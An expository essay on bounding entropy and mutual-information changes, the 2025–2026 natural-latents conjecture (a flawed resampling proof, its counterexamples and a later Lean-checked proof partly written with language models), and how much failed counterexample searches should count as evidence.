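*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) bounds how much the mutual information I(A;S) can change when the joint distribution moves by a total variation of δ. The proof writes I(A;S) = H(A) + H(S) − H(A,S) and applies the sharp entropy bound to each term. When A and S are bits, the bound is δ·ln 3 + 3h(δ), which is 0.179 nats at δ = 0.01.

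Suppose that A and S are initially both 0, and that afterwards they are both 1 with probability 0.01 and both 0 otherwise. The mutual information rises by h(0.01) = 0.056 nats. H(A) and H(S) each rise by 0.056, the most the proof allows. The proof also allows H(A,S) to fall by 0.067, but H(A,S) actually rises by 0.056, so all 0.123 nats of slack come from the bound on H(A,S).

We can instead write I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S). *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (Alhejji and Smith, 2019) proves that H(X|Y) obeys the same continuity bound as H(X), however many values Y takes. The change in I(A;S) is then at most 2h(δ), or 0.112 nats. The true maximum is between 0.056 and 0.112 nats.

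Measuring the slack can also help when the constant is already the best possible in general but loose for the cases of interest. Sason proves the sharp entropy bound by sampling X and Y, one from each distribution, so that they differ as rarely as possible, which is with probability T. If X has the larger entropy, then

H(X) − H(Y) = H(X|Y) − H(Y|X) ≤ H(X|Y) ≤ T·ln(d−1) + h(T).

The last step is Fano's inequality, which bounds the uncertainty about X given a guess that is wrong with probability T. Suppose we are interested only in pairs of distributions on four outcomes where no single probability changes by more than half of T. For (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), T is 0.1 and the entropies differ by 0.325 nats, but the bound is 0.435. Dropping H(Y|X) loosens the bound by 0.069 nats, and Fano's inequality loosens it by another 0.041. Sason's improved proof keeps the information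 that this last step drops, replacing d − 1 with dα − 1, where α is the largest change in any single probability divided by T. Here α is ½ and dα − 1 is 1, so the new bound equals the entropy difference.

In other proofs, no single step can be improved separately. Before Alhejji and Smith's result, the best general bound on changes in conditional entropy used an argument by Andreas Winter. Let X take d values, and let P and Q be joint distributions of X and Y with total variation t. Write P − Q = t·(P₊ − Q₊), where P₊ is the distribution of the probability that P has in excess and Q₊ is the same for Q. Adding t·Q₊ to P gives the same total as adding t·P₊ to Q, so both lead to a common mixture M after division by 1 + t. The proof then uses three facts:

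- H(X|Y) in M is at least the average of its values in P and Q₊.
- H(X|Y) in M exceeds the average of its values in Q and P₊ by at most h(t/(1+t)).
- H(X|Y) always lies between 0 and ln d.

Together they give a bound of t·ln d + (1+t)·h(t/(1+t)), or 0.0630 nats when d = 2 and t = 0.01. Two examples show where this bound is loose. In both, X and Y are always 0 under Q. In the first, Y is also always 0 under P, but X is 1 with probability 0.01. In the second, Y is 1 under P with probability 0.01, and when Y is 1, X is a fair bit.

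| | Y stays 0 | Y changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in H(X\|Y) | 0.0560 | 0.0069 |
| Slack in the lower bound for M | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Slack in the upper bound for M | 0 | 0.0561 |
| Slack in the range from 0 to ln d | 0.0069 | 0 |

The largest possible change is 0.0560, so the pair where Y stays 0 is a worst case. Nearly all the slack for this pair comes from the range. But we can't replace ln d with a smaller number, because the range has no slack when Y changes, so a better proof has to treat the steps together.

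Berta, Costa Rico and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp continuity of quantum conditional entropy*, do this by replacing M with a distribution R that depends only on Q and t. For t ≤ 1 − 1/d, R keeps a share 1 − t of Q and, for each value of Y, moves the rest to other values of X:

R(x,y) = (1−t)·Q(x,y) + t·[Q(y) − Q(x,y)]/(d−1).

In the proof, the change in H(X|Y) is written as a sum of several terms, and D(P_Y||Q_Y) − D(P||R) is dropped, where P_Y and Q_Y are the distributions of Y alone. This difference is never positive, because R and Q have the same distribution of Y and ignoring X cannot increase a divergence. In the worst case above, R equals P, so the difference is zero. The other steps are also exact in that case, so the proof gives the sharp bound t·ln(d−1) + h(t).

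The same idea settled the quantum version, where ln(d²−1) replaces ln(d−1). Mark Wilde conjectured this form in 2020, and Berta and colleagues developed the key idea of the proof with ChatGPT. For the smallest quantum system at t = 0.01, Winter's 2016 bound was 0.0700 nats, less than 5% above the sharp value of 0.0670, and it took ten years to remove that excess.

The slack shows which step to improve only if the search has found a distribution close to the worst case. Someone who had found only the pair where Y changes would have tried to improve the upper bound for M, which has no slack in the worst case.

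## A case from 2025 and 2026: from random to deterministic latent variables

In August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell published an incorrect proof that a certain way of rebuilding a latent variable multiplies its errors by at most 9. Their plots suggested that the true constant was 8 or even 4, but no constant works. They had also used this result to prove a larger conjecture, which is still true. In August 2026, a computer-checked proof established the conjecture with a constant of 1771, while numerical searches suggested that the best constant was below 2.

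In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study natural latents, the variables in this conjecture, to find out when two agents with different internal concepts, such as a person and an AI, can translate between those concepts.

### Two kinds of natural latent

Let X and Y be observed variables, and let Λ be a latent variable, defined by its conditional distribution given X and Y. Λ is a stochastic natural latent if three quantities are small:

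- I(X;Y|Λ), the mediation error. If it is small, Λ explains nearly everything that X and Y share.
- I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X), the redundancy errors. If they are small, X and Y each reveal nearly everything about Λ that the two reveal together.

A deterministic natural latent has the same mediation error, but its redundancy errors are H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). Both are small only if X alone nearly determines Λ and Y alone does too. Since I(Λ;Y|X) is never larger than H(Λ|X), a good deterministic latent is also a good stochastic one.

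The converse is less clear. Suppose X and Y are two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same coin, and Λ is the coin's unknown bias, written to ten decimals. The batches are independent given the bias. Once we know one batch, the other adds only about half a bit of information about Λ. But one batch doesn't determine the later decimals, so H(Λ|X) is about 29 bits. Rounding the bias removes most of this uncertainty, but if we round too coarsely, the batches are no longer close to independent given the rounded value.

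The conjecture is that if some Λ has small stochastic errors, then some Γ has deterministic errors that are at most a constant times larger. This is easy to prove when the stochastic errors are zero. For example, let X and Y each consist of two bits, with the first bit shared and everything else independent. The shared bit together with an unrelated coin toss is a stochastic latent with no error, but the toss adds 1 bit to H(Λ|X). The shared bit alone is a deterministic latent with no error.

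### The resampling claim

To find Γ in general, Wentworth and Lorell first tried to make one of the redundancy errors exactly zero. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* does this by replacing Λ with a new variable Λ′, drawn from the conditional distribution of Λ given Y. Once Y is known, X says nothing more about Λ′, so I(Λ′;X|Y) = 0. The claim was that the other redundancy error stays under control:

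I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9·max{I(Λ;X|Y), I(Λ;Y|X)}.

The first step in the argument was to show that only tiny errors matter. If we replace Λ with a blank symbol 99% of the time, independently of everything else, all the errors shrink to 1% of their size, including the error after resampling. A counterexample with large errors would therefore give us one with errors as small as we like.

For tiny errors, the proof replaced KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))². This is the ordinary squared distance between the vectors of square roots, so the distance covered in several steps is at most the sum of their lengths. Three steps lead from the distribution of Λ′ given X and Y to its distribution given X alone, and each is no longer than the square root of the larger original error, up to a common factor. The total distance is therefore at most three times that length, and squaring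 it gives the factor of 9.

Wentworth and Lorell also used a numerical optimiser to search for the largest I(Λ′;Y|X) at each value of the sum of the two original errors. On the steepest part of the plot, a sum of 0.005 corresponded to a new error of about 0.02, a ratio of 4. The sum can be twice the larger error, so this suggested a constant of 8 in place of 9. But in the worst cases the optimiser found, one original error was five to ten times the other, so the sum was close to the larger error and the constant would be about 4. They identified a step that a better proof might skip, which would leave two steps and a constant of 2² = 4. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the ratio fell to about 1.

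The argument about blank symbols also shows that the largest ratio can only stay the same or rise as the original errors shrink. The part of the plot nearest zero therefore mattered most, but the optimiser was least reliable there. Although the results looked like a true inequality with a loose constant, a reading at 0.005 could not show how high the ratio would go as the errors approached zero.

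### Counterexamples that looked like numerical errors

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof in the autumn of 2025, hoping to improve the constant. They wanted numerical support for a smaller value before trying to prove it. Instead, their program found distributions with ratios above 10.

Gillen and Harwood first blamed the program. They had checked the proof carefully and trusted every step, so one of them spent a full day looking for a numerical error in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and had also attributed them to numerical error. Floating-point rounding was a plausible cause because these distributions put nearly all the probability on a single outcome, which made the errors tiny. Gillen and Harwood had also seen occasional floating-point errors. They recomputed the ratios with SymPy, a Python package for symbolic mathematics that can use as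 many digits as needed, and the violation remained. SymPy also had a bug that occasionally lost precision, and they later switched to Mathematica.

Their examples have several parameters, but three outcomes are enough to show the problem. Let (X,Y) be (0,0) with probability 1 − 2ε, (0,1) with probability ε and (1,1) with probability ε, and let Λ = X. Then I(Λ;Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y|Λ) = 0. The only error is I(Λ;X|Y), which is 2ε bits, because X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when Y = 1 and is always 0 when Y = 0.

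Now resample from Y. When Y = 0, Λ′ is 0. When Y = 1, Λ′ is a fair coin, whatever X is. Someone who knows that X = 0 would expect Λ′ to be 1 with a probability of only about ε/2. Learning that Y = 1 raises this to ½, an increase by a factor of 1/ε. Working out the average gives

I(Λ′;Y|X) ≈ (ε/2)·[log₂(1/ε) + 0.44] bits,

so the ratio to the original error is about ¼·log₂(1/ε) + 0.11.

| ε | I(Λ′;Y\|X) divided by I(Λ;X\|Y) |
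|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.1 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 74.9 |

The ratio rises by about 0.83 each time ε falls by a factor of ten, as expected if the claimed bound is missing a logarithmic factor. In this family, the ratio exceeds 9 only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The claim assumed that every combination of values has a positive probability. Some combinations in this family have zero probability, but giving them small enough positive probabilities changes the ratio as little as we like.

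The example has no mediation error, so adding the mediation error to the denominator doesn't help. Choosing the better of the two variables to resample from doesn't help either, because we can combine two independent copies of the example, with X and Y swapped in the second. Resampling from either variable then fails in one of the copies.

Wentworth and Lorell adapted Gillen and Harwood's code and confirmed the problem with one probability set to 10⁻⁹¹. The violation grew as they increased another parameter. Gillen and Harwood soon found a family of counterexamples in which the ratio goes to infinity, which ruled out every looser constant too.

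### The step that failed

The error was in the step from KL divergence to Hellinger distance. KL divergence is about twice the squared Hellinger distance when Q(x)/P(x) is close to 1 at every outcome that matters, but the proof showed only that the difference between P(x) and Q(x) goes to zero.

Suppose an outcome has probability z under P and z/100 under Q, and a second outcome has the remaining probability. As z goes to zero, the two distributions become almost identical in absolute terms, but the first outcome is still 100 times as likely under P. For small z, D(P||Q) is about 3.62z nats, while twice the squared Hellinger distance is about 1.62z. The approximation is therefore too small by a factor of 2.2, however small z is. If the first outcome is a million times as likely under P, the factor is 6.4.

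The blank symbols cause this situation because they shrink the probabilities under P and Q at the same rate and leave their ratio unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought the step might still hold because the neglected third-order term goes to zero with z. But the second-order term goes to zero just as fast, so the third-order term never becomes small relative to it.

The claim is true for some other measures of error. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version two weeks after the counterexamples. Each condition says that the joint distribution has a certain form. Its error in this version is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the actual distribution and the one with that form. Let e_Y be the error of the condition that Λ depends only on Y, e_X the error of the condition that it depends only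 on X, and e_M the mediation error. Resampling from Y makes e_Y zero, and the new values of the other two are at most

(2√e_Y + √e_X)² and (2√e_Y + √e_M)².

Both are at most 5·(e_X + e_Y + e_M). If the old errors all equal e, each bound is 9e, matching the original constant. The proof again adds up three steps, which is valid here without approximation because the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance.

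In the three-outcome example, the original error is now about 0.62ε bits and the error after resampling is about 0.56ε bits, so the logarithm no longer appears. A reader of Lorell's post suggested that KL divergence behaves differently because the assumptions average over the original distribution, while the conclusion averages over the resampled one. A combination that is rare in the original can become much more common after resampling. In the example, X = 0, Y = 1 and Λ = 1 never occur together in the original, but the corresponding combination has probability ε/2 after resampling.

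Wentworth and Lorell also looked for a replacement that keeps KL divergence. Their chainability conjecture was that if a distribution approximately satisfies two such conditions, imposing both in turn costs at most a constant times the sum of the separate costs. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the version for arbitrary conditions, but the version for the two redundancy conditions is true. Define

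- Q_X, in which Λ depends only on X, with probabilities P(x,y)·P(λ|x)
- Q_Y, in which Λ depends only on Y, with probabilities P(x,y)·P(λ|y)
- R, which averages the second rule over Y, with probabilities P(x,y)·Σ P(y′|x)·P(λ|y′), where the sum is over y′.

Then D(P||R) ≤ D(P||Q_X) + D(P||Q_Y), where the right side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors. They found the two-step proof with the help of a language model. First, D(P||R) = D(P||Q_X) + D(Q_X||R). Second, D(Q_X||R) ≤ D(P||Q_Y), because Q_X and R come from P and Q_Y by the same averaging over Y, and averaging can't increase the divergence.

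The theorem bounds D(P||R), which averages over the original distribution, whereas the failed claim bounded D(Q_Y||R), which averages over the resampled one. In the three-outcome example, D(P||R) is about 1.72ε bits, below the sum, which is 2ε, while D(Q_Y||R) contains the logarithm.

### What happened to the main conjecture

The resampling claim was half of the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell published the same month (∃ means "there exists"). The other half dealt with latents for which one redundancy error is exactly zero and no error can be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell argued that merging some values of such a latent turns it into a function of one observed variable without increasing any error. The constant was 9 because resampling had supposedly multiplied the error bound by 9.

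When resampling failed, the conjecture no longer had a proof. An introductory note to *Natural Latents* explains that the proof had allowed Wentworth and Lorell to write the paper about deterministic latents without losing generality. A later update withdraws that claim. While still checking the counterexamples, they estimated a chance of over 80% that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw.

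However, the counterexamples don't refute the conjecture. In the three-outcome example, resampling makes the latent Λ = X worse, but it isn't needed. Λ is already deterministic given X, and H(Λ|Y) is only 2ε bits, the same as the stochastic error.

For the searches that followed, it is convenient to add up the three errors. The conjecture then says that for all X, Y and Λ, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

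I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C·[I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)].

The earlier version compared the largest error on each side instead of the sums. The best constants in the two versions differ by at most a factor of 3, so one is finite exactly when the other is.

### Searching 2×2 and 3×3 distributions

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen studied the smallest case in detail in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X, flipped with probability q. As before, h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

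Two deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, whose only error is I(X;Y) = 1 − h(q). The other is a copy of X, which makes X and Y conditionally independent, so its only error is H(X|Y) = h(q). For this source, no other function Γ of X and Y does better. We can arrange the four pairs of values in a ring where neighbours have the same X or the same Y. Each pair of neighbours on which Γ differs adds h(q)/2 to H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y). If Γ isn't constant, it must change at least twice around the ring, so this sum is at least h(q).

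The best stochastic latent Λ that Gillen and Harwood found is a fair coin toss when X and Y differ, and equals their common value with probability a when they agree. At q = 0.11, the best a is about 0.949. The redundancy errors are then 0.102 bits each and the mediation error is 0.072 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The best deterministic total is 0.500 bits.

| q | Best deterministic total (bits) | Total for the best latent of this noisy form (bits) | Ratio |
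|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.286 (copy) | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 (copy or constant) | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 (constant) | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 (constant) | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 (constant) | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks at 1.81792, where the copy and the constant are equally good. Noise helps most there because a noisy latent can lie between these two deterministic options. For q ≥ ¼, the best a is ½, which makes Λ an independent coin toss and no better than a constant.

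Gillen and Harwood used computer algebra to confirm that no small change improves the noisy latent. They had not ruled out a better latent that differs more from this one, so they called their result for this family almost a proof. Moving the probabilities of X and Y away from ½ did not raise the ratio.

The search over variables with three values each used two loops. The inner loop looked for the best stochastic and the best deterministic latent for each joint distribution of X and Y. After tens of hours of automated search, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79.

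The true maximum must be at least 1.818, because the 3×3 distributions include the 2×2 ones. The search had therefore missed better distributions. Gillen and Harwood reported many local optima, which became a bigger problem as the variables grew.

They traced a few ratios above the cluster to bad local minima in the inner loop. That loop can also make the ratio too low if it misses the best stochastic latent, and this error is harder to notice because a low ratio doesn't look suspicious. Too small a search space can have the same effect. The main graph for 2×2 distributions allowed Λ only two values, while the general limit for auxiliary variables in this case is five.

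An earlier attempt to refute the conjecture shows how easy it is to miss a better deterministic latent. In this example, Λ is a fair bit, and X and Y are noisy copies of it, each flipped with probability 0.1. With probability 0.44 the noise is the same for both, and otherwise it is independent. The largest stochastic error is 0.091 bits. The person who proposed the example tried seven deterministic candidates, including Λ itself, X, Y and X xor Y, and the largest error for each was more than five times that. This suggested that C might have to be at least 5. But the list left out "X and Y", which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Its largest error is 0.236 bits, so the ratio falls to about 2.6. If the errors are summed instead, the best deterministic latent is a copy of X and the ratio is only 1.74.

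### Why the searches did not lead to a proof

One possible way to prove the conjecture uses only the constant and the two copies. The smallest error among these three is min{I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)}, so it would be enough to show that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. Gillen and Harwood tried to prove this and failed.

For larger variables, no such bound exists. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a latent with zero error, but I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits. A search over 2×2 distributions would never reveal this, because for those distributions the constant and the copies are close to the best deterministic latents, and the graphs of the two errors have similar shapes. A proof has to construct latents that keep part of X and discard the rest.

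They also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the separate divergences. This gives an upper bound on the redundancy errors of the stochastic latent, but the conjecture needs a lower bound. Known inequalities for the reverse direction led to a ratio that grows without bound as the stochastic error goes to zero.

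Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was true. They cited their failure to find a counterexample, the case of zero error, and the apparent success of a version with Jensen–Shannon divergence. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the problem within a year or two.

### From 1771 to less than 7

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof written in Lean, after about a month of experiments with language models that wrote both the argument and the formal code. The proof covers X and Y with any finite number of values, and its constant is 1771. For the largest error instead of the sum, the constant is at most 5313, compared with 9 in the failed proof.

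Lorell did not present the argument in ordinary prose and had not studied closely how it worked. Readers could still rely on it because Lean checks every step, but Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Another researcher had already written a separate formal version of the conjecture by hand, and adapted Lorell's proof to it with a small amount of extra code. A checking program designed to resist deliberate tricks accepted that version too.

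The formal check mattered because language models had produced convincing but flawed arguments on this problem. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable, which reported a similar result with a large constant. The researcher then spent another week trying to formalise the argument, but gave up after each repair was followed by another flaw.

In a related project, a correct proof turned out not to prove the intended theorem. A researcher, working mainly with GPT-5.6, obtained a Lean proof for any number of observed variables, with a constant that depends on that number. The researcher then noticed that the proof used a weaker kind of redundancy than intended. It treated Λ as redundant if one could recover it after losing any one of the variables, whereas the intended definition requires each variable to be enough by itself. The definitions agree for two variables,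 so the two-variable case had not revealed the problem. A later version covers both definitions and the ones between them.

New versions of the proof lowered the original constant of 1771 to 698, then 517, and then 96, all within weeks. Alexis Olson combined the work of several people into a single Lean proof with a constant below 7, so the original was at least 250 times too large.

Meanwhile the lower bound rose. When Lorell published the proof, the best numerical estimate was 1.838, which had come up repeatedly in testing and was close to the 1.82 from 2×2 distributions. Lorell expected the true constant to be about 2. Other researchers soon proved that it is above 1.937 and then at least 1.948, and one raised the lower bound to 1.96. Olson then found an explicit distribution, built from 30 points on a circle, which shows that the constant is above 2. That proof uses interval arithmetic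 and exact fractions instead of Lean.

Olson also proved in Lean that a constant of 2 is enough when X and Y are both binary. Even a perfect search over 2×2 distributions would therefore not have shown that a larger constant is needed, although the best constant for all distributions is strictly greater than 2 and at most 7.

If the best constant is close to 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with the worst case. The researchers hoped that a nearly tight proof would explain why the conjecture is true, and ideally show how to construct Γ from Λ. They also wanted a proof short enough to read.

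### A stricter version that fails

The proved inequality bounds the sum of the three errors, so it allows Γ to have a larger mediation error than Λ if its redundancy errors are small enough. One of the researchers wanted a stronger theorem, in which Γ must explain the link between X and Y at least as well as Λ does:

I(X;Y|Γ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) and H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C·[I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)].

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample, which is easy to check by hand. X is again a fair bit and Y a copy that noise flips with probability q. With probability λ, independently of everything else, Λ reveals X. Otherwise it is blank. Then

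- I(X;Y|Λ) = (1−λ)·I(X;Y), because a blank leaves X and Y as dependent as before
- I(Λ;X|Y) = λ·h(q), because Λ reveals X only a fraction λ of the time
- I(Λ;Y|X) = 0, because Y doesn't affect Λ once X is known.

The constant Γ has a mediation error of I(X;Y). This exceeds (1−λ)·I(X;Y) for every positive λ, so the first condition excludes it. By the argument about the ring of four pairs, every other Γ has redundancy errors that sum to at least h(q), and copying X attains this. The ratio of the redundancy errors is therefore

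h(q)/(λ·h(q)) = 1/λ.

At q = 0.11 and λ = 0.01, Λ has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant Γ exceeds the limit on the mediation error by only 0.005 bits, but that rules it out, so Γ has to be something like a copy of X, with an error of 0.5 bits. This is 100 times the error of Λ, and at λ = 0.001 the ratio is 1,000. As λ goes to 0, the stochastic error vanishes while the deterministic error stays at half a bit, so the claim would still fail with a different exponent or an extra logarithm.

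The same latent does not contradict the proved version. Its three errors add up to 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5 bits, the same as the constant's total, so the ratio is 1. Λ can mix two deterministic latents in any proportion by tossing an independent coin, and its errors then lie on the straight line between theirs. Γ cannot mix latents in this way, so there are gaps between the combinations of errors it can reach. A condition that fixes the mediation error exactly can require a value in one of these gaps.

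Allowing a little slack removes this counterexample. If I(X;Y|Γ) may exceed I(X;Y|Λ) by a fixed amount η, the constant is allowed whenever λ is at most η/I(X;Y), so the ratio in this family can't exceed I(X;Y)/η. If the mediation error may instead double, the constant is allowed for every λ up to ½, and the ratio stays below 2. Neither calculation proves the relaxed version, since other distributions could still violate it.

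Another possible strengthening gives the mediation error a weight w on both sides:

w·I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C·[w·I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)].

The Lean theorem is the case w = 1. It implies a finite constant for every other positive weight, because changing the weight from 1 to w multiplies the constant by at most the larger of w and 1/w. That factor grows without limit as w increases or approaches 0, so a single constant that works for all weights needs a further proof.

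## How much a failed search for counterexamples should count

Failed searches supported both the latent-variable conjecture, which is true, and the four-atom conjecture, which is false. A failed search is evidence for a conjecture only to the extent that the search was likely to find a counterexample if one existed.

### What a failed search adds

Bayes' rule turns this into a formula. Let p be our probability that the conjecture is true before the search, and let d be the probability that the search would find a counterexample if the conjecture were false. If the conjecture is true, the search finds nothing. After a failed search, the probability that the conjecture is true is therefore

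p / [p + (1−p)(1−d)].

Suppose the probability p that the inequality is true is 0.5 before the search. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a counterexample to a false inequality, its failure raises the probability to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If it had only a 10% chance, its failure raises the probability to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If p starts at 0.1, even the failure of a search with a 90% chance raises it only to about 0.53.

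Computing time affects the result only through d, which may have an upper limit below 1. Suppose we think that, if the conjecture is false, there is a 70% chance that every counterexample lies outside the space the program searches. Then d cannot exceed 0.3, so even a perfect search of that space raises the conjecture's probability from 0.5 to only 0.59, and running the program longer cannot raise it further.

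Failed attempts at a proof, by contrast, are evidence against the conjecture. If the attempts so far would have had a 0.2 probability of proving the conjecture were it true, their failure lowers the probability that it is true from 0.5 to 0.44. The same work often produces both a failed proof and a failed search for counterexamples, since for some problems, as the mathematician Gowers (2023) notes, looking for a proof is virtually the same as looking for a counterexample.

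### Pólya, Franklin and Baker

The mathematician George Pólya described this kind of reasoning in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). If a conjecture A implies a consequence B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible, and the gain is larger if B was unlikely without A. Here B is the search's failure to find a counterexample. Since A implies B, Bayes' rule reduces to P(A | B) = P(A)/P(B). With p = 0.5, the probability of finding nothing was 0.55 for the strong search and 0.95 for the weak one, so the strong search's failure was less expected and supports A more.

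A mathematical statement is either true or false, so giving it a probability of 0.91 describes our uncertainty about which it is. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, argues that we need plausible reasoning of this kind because we are not logically omniscient, meaning that we don't see at once everything that follows from the axioms.

Franklin (2016), in *Logical probability and the strength of mathematical conjectures*, goes further and argues that such probabilities are objective. On this view, which goes back to John Maynard Keynes, evidence can partially imply a conjecture, and logic determines how strongly. Two researchers with the same evidence should then agree on how well it supports the conjecture. For a failed search, they would have to agree on d, which they usually have no good way to calculate, so the figure they use is an estimate even if a correct value exists.

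The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Alan Baker, who argued in 2007 that checking cases gives no support at all to a claim about all whole numbers, though he has since changed his mind. Every number we can check is small, and size is known to affect the properties of numbers, so the sample is always biased. One of Pólya's own conjectures shows the problem. In 1919 Pólya found that, for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The pattern first fails at n = 906,150,257, about 600,000 times as far as Pólya had checked.

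Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, still holds that the sample is biased towards small numbers but now argues that the bias helps. Small numbers include extreme cases, such as the only even prime, and combine properties that rarely occur together among larger numbers. This makes them a severe test, just as measuring 1,000 professional athletes tests a supposed limit on human strength better than measuring 1,000 people at random. Baker also appeals to mathematical practice. Pólya wrote that checked cases give mathematicians the confidence to attempt a difficult proof, and Franklin had argued that mathematicians could not choose which conjectures to work on unless the evidence favoured some over others.

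Baker makes an exception for claims that are more likely to fail as numbers grow. For example, no small number is a sum of two cubes in three different ways, but 87,539,319 is.

### Small alphabets

Searches for counterexamples to entropy inequalities also mostly cover small cases. Dougherty and colleagues gave each variable 2 to 10 values, and the searches on latent variables mostly used two or three values.

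Baker's newer argument explains why these searches often succeed. Constants, copies, independent fair bits and their xor each make some entropy or mutual information as small or as large as possible, so they refute many false inequalities at once.

But entropy inequalities also fall under Baker's exception, because the largest violation never shrinks as the variables are allowed more values. In the latent-variable problem, for example, a search over binary variables cannot find the best constant. For implications between conditional independences, there is no computable bound on how many values a counterexample may need.

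A theorem can remove the bias by showing that the cases searched include the worst one. For an inequality between two f-divergences, a theorem shows this for pairs of coin-flip distributions, so the only remaining doubt is whether the program searched the two coin probabilities properly. If the program had a 0.99 probability of finding a violation if one existed, its failure to find one raises the probability that the inequality is true from 0.5 to about 0.99.

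The reason to expect counterexamples in the range searched need not be a full theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, the case study in Paseau's *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* (2023), is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Programs have checked it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Baker points out that larger even numbers tend to have more such sums, so a counterexample is more likely among small numbers than large ones. The same amount of checking gives much less support to an entropy conjecture without any such reason.

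### A conjecture that failed in high dimension

Quantum information theory provides a hard example. Physicists describe a quantum state by a density matrix. Its eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The entropy of the state is the entropy of that distribution. A quantum channel turns input states into output states, usually with some noise. The channel's minimum output entropy, H_min, is the lowest entropy its output can have.

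Now run two channels side by side. If we choose the best input for each separately, the total output entropy is the sum of the two minima. But the inputs can also be entangled, which means that their joint state is not a mixture of separate states. The additivity conjecture was that entanglement never helps:

H_min(Φ₁ ⊗ Φ₂) = H_min(Φ₁) + H_min(Φ₂) for all channels Φ₁ and Φ₂,

where Φ₁ ⊗ Φ₂ is the pair of channels used together. Classical channels always satisfy this equation. In 2004 Peter Shor proved that the conjecture is equivalent to several others, including one about how fast quantum channels can carry ordinary messages. If entangled inputs never raise that rate, it is much easier to calculate.

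The numerical evidence came from small systems. Osawa and Nagaoka tested the version about message rates in *Numerical Experiments on The Capacity of Quantum Channel with Entangled Input States* (2000). They chose channels more or less at random, with inputs and outputs of dimension 2 or 3, and concluded that additivity always seemed to hold. Their algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the highest rate. In seven of the eight pairs they print, the joint rate matches the sum of the two separate rates to within 0.000001. In the eighth, it is 0.00002 lower. The true maximum cannot be lower than the sum, so either the table has a misprint or the algorithm stopped too early.

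The same additivity question can be asked about the Rényi entropies, a family with a parameter p in which p = 1 gives the ordinary entropy. Until 2007 the only known violations for p > 1 came from one type of channel and its close variants, and none was known for p below 4.79. Ruskai's *Open Problems in Quantum Information Theory* (2007) reports a "very limited" search for new violations in dimensions 4 and 5, which found nothing. That summer Andreas Winter and Patrick Hayden proved that random channels of high dimension violate additivity for every p > 1. As Ruskai noted, the dimension they needed grew without limit as p approached 1, so the original conjecture survived. But the result showed that low dimensions were a poor guide to a very similar question, which should have reduced everyone's estimate of d.

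A year later, Hastings (2008), *Superadditivity of communication capacity using entangled inputs*, refuted the conjecture, which the paper described as "widely believed to be true". The first channel in the counterexample applies one of D unitary matrices, which represent reversible operations, to an input of dimension N. The second applies one of the complex conjugates of those matrices. Hastings chose the matrices at random, with D large and N much larger.

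Suppose for simplicity that each channel picks every matrix with probability 1/D. The proof compares two kinds of input:

- **A maximally entangled input.** If the two channels pick matching matrices, this state comes out unchanged. That happens with probability 1/D. The other D² − D combinations each have probability 1/D² and can at best give that many distinguishable outputs. The joint output entropy is therefore at most (1/D)·ln D + (1 − 1/D)·ln D², which equals 2·ln D − (ln D)/D.
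- **Separate inputs.** If N is large enough, some choice of matrices leaves each channel with an output entropy of at least about ln D − c/D for every input, where c is a fixed number. The sum is then at least about 2·ln D − 2c/D.

When ln D is greater than 2c, the entangled input has lower output entropy than any product input, by at least about (ln D − 2c)/D. This guaranteed gap is small because D must be large for ln D to exceed 2c, and the difference is then divided by D.

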